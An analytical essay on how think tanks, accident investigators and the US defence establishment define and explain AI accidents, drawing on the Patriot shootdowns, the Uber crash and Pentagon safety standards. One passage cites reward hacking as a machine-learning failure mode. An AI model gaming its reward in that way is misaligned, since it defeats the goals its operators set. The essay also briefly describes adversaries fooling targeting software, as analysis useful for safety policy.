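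Of the scenarios, "Phantom missile launches" includes the most beyond what its label describes. In it, Global Eye, an American missile defence system, can launch interceptors without waiting for human approval. It mistakes a glare over the Bering Strait for a series of missile launches, and fires its interceptors. Chinese commanders see the interceptors on radar, believe they are under attack and order a retaliatory strike.

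The robustness label covers only the misread glare. The accident also required someone to decide that the system could fire on its own, and Chinese commanders to misread real interceptors. Better image recognition might have prevented the launch, but it would not have helped anyone in China understand what the interceptors were for.

The endnotes for this scenario cite the USS Vincennes and the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when a warning system reported incoming American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report wrong. Arnold and Toner combined a false alarm with a misidentified aircraft and left out any officer who doubted the warning. They described the Chinese decision in one sentence, which is enough for an illustration but doesn't explain why commanders would mistake a few interceptors for an attack.

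"Insurgents trick targeting system" is hard to call an accident, because the insurgents planned it. They steal the source code of an Air Force targeting system from a contractor's server and use it to design patterns that the software will misread. They paint one pattern on their vehicles and another on school buses. Air Force analysts, acting in the heat of the moment, order strikes that kill 140 children.

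Arnold and Toner had contrasted accidents with intentional misuse, but they put this story under robustness because the software misinterpreted its input. The Air Force did not mean to kill the children. Still, the obvious lessons are about protecting the code and taking more time before a strike. Making the software harder to fool would solve only part of the problem.

In "Ambulance chaos", New York hospitals use software called Routr to spread emergency patients around the city during a bad flu season. It works very well for two months. Then, at the new year, it starts sending ambulances from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens, and patients suffer and die in the traffic outside. The dispatchers notice the odd pattern but do nothing. One later explains that the system "had made weird decisions before that always turned out to be genius".

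The definition of an assurance failure fits this story badly, because the dispatchers were monitoring the system and nothing in the story suggests they could not step in. They had learned to doubt their own judgement, much like the captain of USS Sides when he deferred to Vincennes.

Several of the real events behind the scenarios had nothing to do with machine learning. The first blackout story drew on Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018, and the tanker story on a passage in Perrow's *Normal Accidents*. The chip factory story, one of the purest cases of model failure, drew partly on hackers' sabotage of a German steel mill. Arnold and Toner had good reason to borrow these events, since AI had so far been used mostly in lower-stakes settings such as news feeds and advertising. But this also means that much of the danger they attributed to AI existed before it.

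### Risk factors and recommendations

Arnold and Toner named five factors that they expected to make severe accidents more likely.

The first was competitive pressure, which can lead companies, militaries and governments to deploy faulty systems or cut corners on testing and training. Arnold and Toner's example was the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing rushed to develop, test and certify to compete with an Airbus aircraft. Two of the planes crashed, killing hundreds of people. Arnold and Toner acknowledged that the 737 MAX "does not use machine learning", so by their own account it was not an AI accident, but they included it because the haste was familiar. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had cited similar pressure to argue that the accident category was too narrow.

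Another factor was complexity. If many components depend on each other in ways nobody fully understands, one component's mistake can spread unpredictably. Some systems also act too fast for anyone to intervene. The brief cites Scharre's essay on flash wars for this point, although the brief's text mentions only "severe real-world harm", not war. Complexity and speed together come close to Perrow's two conditions for a normal accident.

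The remaining factors concern users and scale. AI tools can look simpler than they are, so people may rely on them without enough training. Even trained people lose concentration over long periods of routine use. And if every car in a fleet uses the same image recognition model, one flaw in the model can make any of them crash. Arnold and Toner compared this to Microsoft Windows, which hackers attack because so many people use it.

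All five are conditions in which people build and use a model, rather than faults inside it. An organization could improve or worsen most of them without changing any code.

The recommendations return to the technology. Arnold and Toner wanted the federal government to do four things:

- **Collect reports of accidents and near misses.** They suggested following the aviation incident database of the National Transportation Safety Board. The government could protect companies' confidential information, set common reporting standards or make some reports compulsory.
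- **Fund safety research.** Government and industry were spending billions on AI research each year, and almost none of it went to safety.
- **Develop standards and tests.** Congress would pay the National Institute of Standards and Technology to build a National AI Testbed, where public agencies and companies could stress-test their systems.
- **Work with other countries.** This meant mainly allies and international bodies, though they added that accidents might be an opening to China.

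Research and testing are suited to preventing accidents caused by model failure. A good test set would probably have revealed the skin-cancer app's flaws before its release, but it would not have put a lookout back on the tanker. Incident reporting could help with more kinds of accidents if investigators ask about staffing, training and time pressure, as they do after plane crashes. No recommendation deals directly with competitive pressure, although it comes first among the risk factors. None would require human approval for an interceptor launch, or give Washington a way to tell Beijing that a launch was a mistake.

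### What readers took from the brief

On its web page for Arnold and Toner's brief, CSET summarises the subject as the growing cost of "malfunctions". Yasmin Tadjdeh began with war instead, opening her September 2021 article in the defence magazine National Defense, *How AI Could Go Disastrously Wrong*, with the phantom missile launches.

Tadjdeh called the story a "doomsday" scenario and added that the enemy missiles might carry nuclear warheads, a detail that is not in the original. She then listed the three failure types without pointing out that none of them covers the Chinese response. Toner told her that AI was particularly risky in the military because failure was more likely there and weapons raised the stakes, and named robustness as a top concern. Two days after the article appeared, CND Salisbury, a local branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in England, reposted its opening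 in *Algorithmic Warfare* (2021).

Business readers interpreted the brief differently. According to CSET's notice *AI in Automotive*, the electronics trade magazine EE Times used the brief in an article about AI in cars. The consultancy and news site OODA Loop recommended the brief to companies as a blueprint for reporting and analysing their own accidents. In OODA Loop's *“AI Accidents” framework from the Georgetown University CSET* (2021), Daniel Pereira placed a definition from Perrow directly above the three failure types.

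In the passage that OODA Loop quoted, Perrow defines an accident as substantial damage to a system that disrupts its future output, and damage to a single part as only an incident. Arnold and Toner instead sorted accidents by cause. Read literally, Perrow's definition would not cover a wrongful arrest caused by a facial recognition system, because the system goes on working as before. Pereira did not comment on the difference. He also misreported the chip factory story, giving the fatal instruction as "improve energy efficiency", which in the original is only an example of the goals that managers could set.

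### From accidents to catastrophes

In 2024, CNAS, the think tank that had published Danzig's report, organised much of the same material around a different word in *Catalyzing Crisis*. Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote the report for national security officials trying to follow the arguments about AI after the release of ChatGPT. They thought public debate had split between present harms such as discrimination and the possibility of human extinction, and that officials were overlooking the dangers in between.

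CNAS defined a catastrophic event by the level of response it requires. An emergency requires a local response, a disaster a regional one, and a catastrophe a response from the highest levels of the state. The effects of a catastrophe are at first "unmanageable or mismanaged" and include large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization.

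Sharkey had wanted one word for events of every size, but Drexel and Withers sorted them by size into named categories so that officials could discuss catastrophes without first having to agree about extinction. By their test, the Chinese retaliatory strike would very probably be a catastrophe, while the skin-cancer app, with hundreds of deaths spread over several years, probably would not.

CNAS's definition of a catastrophe covers both intended and unintended harm. Its examples include faster production of biological weapons, financial meltdowns caused by AI trading and "accidental weapons exchanges from AI-enabled command and control systems". There, "accidental" describes the weapons exchanges, whereas CSET's title had applied the word to AI. Under CNAS's definition, a crisis can also count as a catastrophe partly because officials mismanage it.

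Drexel and Withers grouped the causes under four headings. Technical safety challenges include CSET's types, worded slightly differently, and poor calibration, where a system is more or less confident than its accuracy justifies. New capabilities are dangerous even if nothing malfunctions, because a model that helps someone make a weapon may be working perfectly.

CNAS's other two headings cover people and institutions. One, the integration of AI into complex systems, includes tight coupling, the loss of human skills and the "lumberjack effect", in which people who rely heavily on automation do worse when it fails. The other, the conditions of AI development, includes competitive pressure, weak safety cultures and too little spending on safety research. Arnold and Toner had treated much of this as risk factors for accidents, but CNAS gave it the same standing as technical failure and argued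 that catastrophe was most likely when several of these problems occurred together.

CNAS also considered China an unusually likely source of an AI catastrophe because of the government's drive to accelerate AI, its record of mismanaging crises and its censorship of information about accidents. These are organizational causes at the level of a state. Censorship might well cause Chinese officials to learn about a problem late, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to compare accident rates, so the claim about likelihood deserves some caution. CNAS listed corporate and geopolitical competition among the general conditions of AI development, so the drive to accelerate AI is not unique to China.

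The two think tanks gave rather different advice about other countries. Arnold and Toner thought that China faced the same accident risks as other AI powers, while CNAS wanted the United States to prepare for catastrophes abroad that might spread to it. CNAS also recommended international measures where appropriate, building on norms for autonomous weapons and for AI in nuclear command.

CNAS asked companies, officials and journalists to distinguish more precisely between catastrophic and existential risks, but did not ask for the same care with "accident". The Homeland Security Digital Library's summary of the findings, *AI and Catastrophic Risks for National Security*, kept the phrase about accidental weapon exchanges and the claim about China, but dropped the point about censoring information on accidents.

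### "Incident" and "harm"

Later publications from both organizations used words other than "accident" in their titles. In July 2024, a CNAS notice for the event *AI Catastrophic Risks and National Security* described *Catalyzing Crisis* as part of the center's "AI Safety and Stability project". CNAS now lists the same work under *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*. Withers also wrote *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) with Egan and Michaels, and its subtitle refers to managing "AI risks". Titles are weak evidence, though, and people at CNAS may well have kept saying "accident".

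The change is clearer at CSET. In July 2023 it published *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, and it later used that framework to classify more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reported harms and near misses. The word "incident" was in use at CSET before then. Arnold and Toner had cited the same database as their evidence that AI accidents were already happening.

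Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, used those cases to identify six ways harm comes about, then checked them against a random sample of 200. The three intentional ones are systems designed to do harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which results from using a system in a particular setting. By then the database held more than 1,200 incidents, 279 of them added since the start of 2025.

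Hoffmann warned that policies aimed only at models could miss failures of oversight and integration harm, the areas where the 2021 recommendations were weakest. Her cases come from journalism, so they over-represent incidents that attract attention. She accepted that several mechanisms can operate at once and that intention is a matter of degree. When she couldn't tell whether a developer meant to cause harm, she assumed the harm was unintentional.

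Hoffmann's scheme solves some of the problems in the earlier one. The painted school buses would count as an attack on an AI system, and the case of the dispatchers who watched the ambulances pile up would count as a failure of human oversight. The Chinese retaliatory strike is still hard to classify, because she required a direct link between a system's behaviour and the harm, and in that story a foreign government's decision comes between them.

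## When did policy writers blame the organization instead of the model?

Policy writers were blaming organizations by 2016, and accident investigators had done so before them. Two cases shaped the discussion. American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In both cases, investigators found faults in the machine and also examined training, staffing and design decisions.

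Blaming the organization can mean two things. Perrow thought that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them. Investigators usually conclude that somebody could have seen the problem coming and did not deal with it. Policy writers tended to quote Perrow and then describe cases that at least partly fit the investigators' explanation.

### Scharre on autonomous weapons

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) wanted to help defence professionals think about weapons that would choose and attack targets on their own. He set aside law and ethics and assumed that such a weapon could work properly under most conditions. That left the risk that it would stop doing what its operator intended.

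That is close to model failure, but Scharre's measure of the danger included both the chance of a fault and how much damage a weapon could do before a person could correct it. He compared two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that someone has already picked out. The Harpy, a small aircraft that crashes into its target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same faulty targeting software, the Harpy would have far more time to find something it should not hit. An armed drone that needed no approval to fire could keep firing until it ran out of missiles.

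He also worried, as Arnold and Toner later did, that every copy of a system could share the same flaw. Large numbers of identical weapons might all attack their own side, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once.

Drawing on Perrow, Scharre argued that testing and training could reduce these risks but never remove them. He reviewed Three Mile Island, Apollo 13, the two lost space shuttles and the Fukushima meltdown, and said the cause was not "sloppy or lazy" organizations. In his account, they employed skilled engineers who cared about safety but could not foresee every combination of faults, so an accident could happen even when the organization had done little wrong. (Challenger fits this account poorly, since engineers had warned about the shuttle's seals before the launch.) Scharre's main advice was to design weapons that keep a person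 in the loop wherever possible, so that somebody can halt them when they start to fail.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Scharre's report uses the Patriot missile system as its military example. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

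At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to an air base in Kuwait. The date comes from the Ministry of Defence summary quoted by The Register (2004); Scharre gives 24 March. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Friendly aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which should have corrected the error, but it failed. The battery needed human approval to fire, and the operator accepted the software's classification.

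The Army then kept its batteries on standby. On 2 April one of them picked up what looked like a ballistic missile but was a false signal, probably caused by electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready" so that it could fire if necessary. But the battery was in automatic mode, so this made it fire, which the operator either did not know or had forgotten. The interceptor killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. According to Scharre, it was still unclear in 2016 why a missile launched at a target that did not exist had hit a real aircraft.

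The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, counted these among three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot. In the third, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that it had taken for an enemy one. The board found three main problems:

- **Identification.** The IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it.
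- **Isolation.** Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar planes did not share information nearly as well as people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- **Operating philosophy.** The software, displays and rules suited a heavy missile attack, and crews had learned to trust the software. In Iraq they dealt with nine missile engagements among some 41,000 coalition flights.

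Other inquiries focused more on the crews' preparation. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and their skills at tracking everything else in the sky had atrophied. Scharre quotes a later Army investigation that criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". In the report covered by The Register, British defence minister Ivor Caplin blamed the IFF failure but also mentioned inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them.

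The Army could count these deaths in two ways. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory found friendly fire in two of 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, and called that rate unacceptable. It led the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre to ask for a separate study of human performance. The Defense Science Board pointed out that 60 Patriot units and 41,000 flights gave the system millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could kill someone. Both calculations are right, but the first raises the question of whether the Patriot suited this war at all, while the second makes the deaths look like rare bad luck that became certain over so many chances.

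Scharre used the second calculation and called the shootdowns normal accidents. That label seems about right for White's death, which followed a phantom missile, a misunderstood firing mode and a hit that nobody could explain. It fits the Tornado shootdown much less well, because the Army already knew about the IFF problem. Scharre wrote that both this failure and the operator's uncritical trust were preventable, and he blamed poor design and training.

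The Tornado shootdown also weakens Scharre's main remedy, keeping a person in the loop, because a person approved the shot. He treated this as a warning about automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine reports. CNAS later published Hawley (2017), by the researcher who led the Army's efforts after 2003 to make Patriot operators more vigilant, so the think tank could also draw on practical experience.

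### Maas on regulation

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar then at the University of Copenhagen, extended the argument from weapons to AI in general in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018). He thought factory robots, self-driving cars and misbehaving chatbots were misleading examples for regulators because they made accidents look smaller and rarer than they would be. He was more worried about networks of opaque systems in which an error spreads before anyone can stop it.

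Maas applied Perrow's two conditions, complexity and tight coupling, to AI systems. They are complex because nobody can fully inspect how a trained network reaches its answers or test it in every situation it might encounter. Many are tightly coupled because they act faster than people can follow, especially in financial markets, cyberspace and war. Like Sagan, Maas warned that added safety devices can themselves cause failures.

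Maas also argued that developers working to a deadline may not report an anomaly that seems minor, and that a company may keep an incident to itself because the details would reveal how its system works. Competition adds to the pressure to deploy early. He made exceptions for some fields. A biased sentencing algorithm does real harm, he wrote, but courts act slowly enough for someone to catch its errors. In healthcare, transport and infrastructure, everyone involved has an interest in safety, which might encourage rivals to share what they learn.

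Maas concluded that accidents would happen even if governments agreed on good standards, and that rules on liability and insurance would have to allow for this. He did not want regulators to rely on a human in the loop. The person might only be there to take the fall, or become what the researcher M. C. Elish had called a "moral crumple zone". He suggested these measures instead:

- loosen the connections between systems, or make the systems easier to understand;
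- limit a system's speed or autonomy outside the setting it was built for;
- encourage organizations to share incident reports and good practice;
- use a variety of AI designs, so that one flaw does not disable everything at once.

Maas called this advice "largely speculative", and parts of it are hard to reconcile with his diagnosis. He thought a near miss involving AI might have no recognisable signature, in which case nobody would know to report it. Slowing a system down also gives up some of the speed that people bought it for. But he did ask regulators to change how institutions use AI as well as how engineers build it, which a purely technical definition of an accident would not require.

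### The Uber crash

Transport was one of Maas's more reassuring examples. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash to argue that classifying such events as accidents leaves out the causes that matter. Commentators had first blamed "incredibly brittle" vision systems. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had deliberately turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the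 self-driving unit.

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their Lawfare article in February 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had released only preliminary findings. Fortune (2018), citing those findings, had reported that Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its self-driving system was in control, to reduce "erratic behavior". The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) came out nine months after the article. It supports much of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, but it also describes serious flaws in the perception software.

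| Seconds before impact | What Uber's system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and assumed she was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Returned to "unknown object" and planned to steer around it |
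| 1.2 | Recognised a bicycle in the car's path and held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not tell that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. The commentators who blamed the vision system were partly right, because the car detected an object early enough but never identified it as a pedestrian.

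The car also had two emergency braking systems. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that Volvo's could not run alongside Uber's, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber's system was on, but engineers had built in the one-second delay because they worried about false alarms. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, not just to make an unavoidable one less severe.

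The evidence favours Zwetsloot and Dafoe's view that the missing brake would have saved Herzberg. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had some interest in the result. Uber's motives are harder to confirm. Its concern about false alarms fits the claim that the brake was oversensitive, but the NTSB mentioned neither competitors nor the chief executive in its findings or its statement of probable cause.

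The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. The NTSB listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing causes, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two to one. It could check afterwards whether operators had been paying attention, but rarely did. The NTSB also faulted Arizona's oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

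According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of actions and decisions by Uber. Arizona prosecutors had already said that the company was not criminally liable. The operator therefore looks rather like Maas's crumple zone, although the NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

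The crash is better evidence of organizational breakdown than of structural risk, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe used it to illustrate. Their test for structural risk was whether the danger would remain if one party behaved differently. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, monitored operators in real time, turned the Volvo's automatic braking back on and changed the software to keep an object's history. The NTSB thought such changes reduced the risk or began to address its causes, and Uber made them all without any change in the market around it.

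*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later online essay written with Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, and so describes the crash as partly an accident and partly a product of bad incentives. (It also mistakes Herzberg for a passenger.) One commenter objected that the engineers had chosen to look good at the expense of safety. The discussion of whether "accident" was the right word ended with a scale borrowed from law, which runs from intent through recklessness and negligence to accident, meaning harm that nobody could have been expected to foresee. By that standard Herzberg's death was not an accident, because Uber's training covered jaywalking and its operators had told investigators that they sometimes met pedestrians crossing mid-block.

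### Safety as a property of the whole system

The engineering discipline of system safety deals with cases like this. Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers, treats safety as a product of how technical parts, people and institutions work together. A part can do exactly what its designers wanted and still help cause a disaster, as Uber's braking delay did. Testing each part separately will not reveal this. Nobody can therefore call an AI model safe without knowing who will use it, for what, under whose supervision and how it can be stopped. Hoffmann's category of integration harm is based on much the same idea.

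The view that accidents come from missing or badly designed controls is more hopeful than Perrow's, because an institution can add better controls. It also leaves the institution with less excuse for calling the next disaster inevitable.

*Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, looks for the causes of accidents in how armed forces buy software. It argues that both Perrow's theory and the rival high-reliability school overlook this stage. Militaries often hand development to contractors and give the people who will use the system little say, so a decision that matters in battle may be decades old. The article's cases include the Patriot shootdowns and USS Vincennes.

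The argument fits the Patriot well. Its designers had a heavy missile attack in mind, and a crew in Kuwait could hardly redesign the displays in the field. The argument also makes it harder to blame "the organization" as a whole, because the battery, the Army's training system, the procurement office and the contractor are separate bodies that would each need to make different changes.

### Failures that management may not prevent

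The argument against blaming the organization is that some failures of learned systems are new, and no management practice yet prevents them. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* also starts from the Patriot, but concludes that new systems may introduce new types of error, which buyers and overseers need to understand. Maas supplied some of the technical grounds. People can alter an image so that a neural network misreads it while a human notices nothing, even without access to the network's training data. When a network fails, its developers may be unable to reconstruct why.

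A good safety culture does not remove these problems. An airline can train a pilot out of a bad habit because instructors know what the habit is. If developers cannot say which inputs will make a model fail, a company that tests carefully may still miss one that leads to a death. The historical cases are not evidence against this objection, because Vincennes and the Patriot involved older kinds of automation. Even Uber's worst mistakes, such as discarding an object's history, were ordinary design decisions that engineers could find and reverse.

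The NTSB argued that a company need not prevent every perception failure if it can contain them. It accepted that identifying objects is difficult for any self-driving system, but criticised Uber for having too few other layers of protection. This argument is convincing for a test car, which can usually brake and has room for a second employee. It is less convincing for weapons, because stopping may also be dangerous and the enemy is looking for ways to cause failures. It is least convincing in the case Scharre feared, where a whole fleet fails at once, because a backup that runs the same model may make the same mistake.

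The organizational explanation is strong for the cases policy writers had, but weaker as a prediction about systems that nobody understands well. It would still be unwise to delay organizational fixes until the technical problems are solved, since some fixes require no new science. Uber, for example, could have put a second person in the car with what it already knew.

### How far the idea reached officials

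Officials who investigate accidents already largely accepted this argument. In 2005, the Defense Science Board's recommendations included repairing the IFF system and giving Patriot crews more control, and Scharre reported that the Army had since corrected the problems in its equipment and training. The argument also reached people working on arms control. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* in 2016, and Scharre, who thanked UNIDIR's John Borrie for his comments, wanted UN discussions of autonomous weapons to cover safety.

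It had less effect on policy written before an accident had happened. Arnold and Toner's recommendations, for example, mostly concerned the technology. One likely reason is that investigators can identify a company that cut its crews, but someone writing about future accidents does not know which institution will fail. It is also easier to ask a government for a testbed than to tell it that its own procurement office may cause an accident.

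The NTSB's six recommendations after Herzberg's death were about how companies and governments manage safety, and none was for a better vision system. The NTSB wanted Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system, and it wanted the federal road safety agency to make developers submit safety assessments, which the agency would then evaluate. It also asked Arizona to make companies apply before testing and explain how they would deal with inattentive operators, and asked the association of state vehicle administrators to urge the other states to do the same. But the NTSB can only recommend, and when it reported in November 2019, the federal assessments were still voluntary and Arizona, 20 months after the crash, had not set up an approval process.

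## What did defence departments and governments write about AI accidents?

Defence officials mostly used words other than "accident". The US military already called unintended harm a "mishap", and its policy on autonomous weapons had used "failures" and "unintended engagements" since 2012, four years before Amodei and colleagues defined accidents for machine learning. An international declaration on military AI used "accidents" in 2023 but did not define it.

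The military's terms are more exact than "AI accident" and cover human error as well as faulty software. But they are of little use for describing how one mistake could start a war. A commission that Congress created in 2018 made the most serious official attempt to explain that.

### Mishaps

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, is the standard that engineers and contractors use to look for dangers in military equipment. It defines a mishap as one or more events that unintentionally kill, injure or sicken people, damage or destroy equipment or other property, or harm the environment. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, such as faulty wiring that could start a fire.

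This definition limits which kinds of harm count as a mishap, but not what causes them. Under the standard, a system includes people, data and services as well as hardware and software, so an operator's error can cause a mishap, as can a coding error. "Mishap" therefore covers more causes than Amodei and colleagues' "accident", which results from poor design of an AI system, but it covers fewer kinds of harm. Arnold and Toner included wrongful arrests among their AI accidents, but an arrest that injures nobody and damages nothing is not a mishap.

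Staff on a weapons programme grade each hazard by how bad the mishap could be and how likely it is. The worst grade, "catastrophic", covers a possible death or a loss of at least $10 million. "Improbable" generally means less than one chance in a million, and a catastrophic but improbable mishap counts as a medium risk. An official with the right authority has to accept the remaining risk before the programme exposes anyone to it. If the risk is serious or high, a representative of the system's users must also agree.

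The Department of Defense ranks the remedies from most to least effective:

1. choose a design or material that removes the hazard;
2. change the design so that a mishap is less likely or less severe;
3. add safety features or devices;
4. add warning devices;
5. rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

Programmes should avoid relying on the fifth remedy alone for the two most severe grades of mishap. Under this ranking, teaching Patriot crews to distrust their software would come last, well behind giving them a better identification system.

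The standard predates most military machine learning. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), presented at a defence industry conference in October 2023, said that the standard contained no guidance on AI. Green, a Navy safety engineer, was giving his own views, but he quoted the cover letter of a revision that the Air Force had drafted in January 2021. The letter said that analysts had for years assumed that software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. It said that this assumption no longer held and that the guidance on machine learning was "woefully lacking". The gap affects the grading because nobody can put the probability of a mishap at less than one in a million without some idea of which inputs would cause it.

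Green also showed his audience the office-cleaning robot from Amodei and colleagues' 2016 paper. He listed reward hacking and similar problems as possible "failure modes", and used "mishap" for what might follow, such as a crash or an explosion. The 2016 paper had used "accident" for the harmful behaviour itself. Green's scheme separates the fault from the damage, so a robot could fail badly without causing a mishap. It also counts some human faults as failures, including operators trusting a system too much or ignoring it.

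The revision was slow to arrive. The Pentagon changed the standard on 27 September 2023, but Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explained that the purpose was to add civilian harm. A wider plan on protecting civilians had called for weapon features such as a way to abort an attack after launch. The change did not deal with AI, but it brought a standard written largely to protect the military's own people and property closer to covering whom a weapon hits. Slides by DeLuca (2024) include the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office in the structure of the group reviewing the standard. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), still lists the September 2023 version as current.

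The military is less strict in everyday usage. The Air Force Safety Center's *Mishap Investigation Process* uses "accident" and "mishap" interchangeably for anything from an aircraft crash to an ankle sprained at work. The Center's *Aviation Statistics* lists incident investigations as a separate type, alongside those for mishaps, hazards and nuclear surety. In a glossary, the Center warns that agencies tend to define the same term differently.

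### Unintended engagements

A mishap can involve any equipment, but the Department of Defense has a more specific term, "unintended engagement", for weapons that can choose their own targets. Its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines the term as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

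The directive also defines the "failures" that cause unintended engagements. A system fails when it loses some of its intended function, or seems to, or when it cannot perform as designed. Causes of failure include human error, poor interaction between people and machines, coding errors, jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and unexpected situations on the battlefield.

The Pentagon's terms cover much more than model failure. An operator can cause a failure by misunderstanding a display, and an enemy can cause one on purpose. Arnold and Toner's story of the painted school buses is awkward to call an "accident", but it easily fits the Pentagon's terms because the enemy causes a failure and the Air Force then kills children it did not intend to target.

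It is less clear whether the definition covers Iran Air Flight 655. Captain Rogers meant to hit the aircraft on his screen but had misidentified it, and the definition does not specify whether that counts as intending to hit the actual aircraft. But excluding mistaken identity would also exclude many friendly fire incidents, so the sensible reading includes it.

This vocabulary did not come from AI safety research either. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted the first version of the directive, dated 21 November 2012, which already had both terms and almost the same list of causes. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) called the 2023 version the first major update since then. He had led the drafting of the original, so he already had a more precise official vocabulary when he later wrote about accidents for think-tank readers.

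The directive's remedies cover both machines and organizations. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the displays, and the armed services must certify that those operators know what the system can do.

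Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military fields them. In the second review, officials check that somebody is monitoring changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

Many weapons do not need this senior review. One exemption covers operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis, the weapons in the best-known shootdowns, do roughly this kind of work and would probably be exempt, although the rules on testing, training and displays would still apply to them. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". This is a reasonable ground for a waiver, but people are also most likely to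 cut corners when a need is urgent.

The 2023 directive relies on MIL-STD-882E for system safety. Green said this standard had no guidance on AI, and the Pentagon's own Air Force drafters had found it inadequate for AI weapons in 2021. The directive partly fills this gap with separate requirements for testing AI.

The Department of Defense directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission. It rules out never firing, which would be the safest policy, and leaves officials to decide what level is acceptable.

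The directive also does little to address escalation. In Arnold and Toner's missile-defence story, firing at a glare would certainly be a failure, but it might not count as an unintended engagement because there was nothing there for the interceptors to hit. The directive requires changes to American weapons, training and approvals, none of which would let Beijing know what had happened.

### A word that disappeared

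The directive also requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's five AI principles, an early draft of which did mention escalation. That draft, the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, proposed in October 2019 that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The board, a group of outside advisers, had consulted experts, officials and the public for a year. Under "governable", it wanted people or automatic controls to be able to switch off systems that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior".

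The version that Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted in February 2020 refers only to "unintended behavior", according to the Department of Defense release. The shorter wording doesn't exclude escalatory behaviour, but testers working from it have no reminder to ask whether another country might mistake a system's error for an attack.

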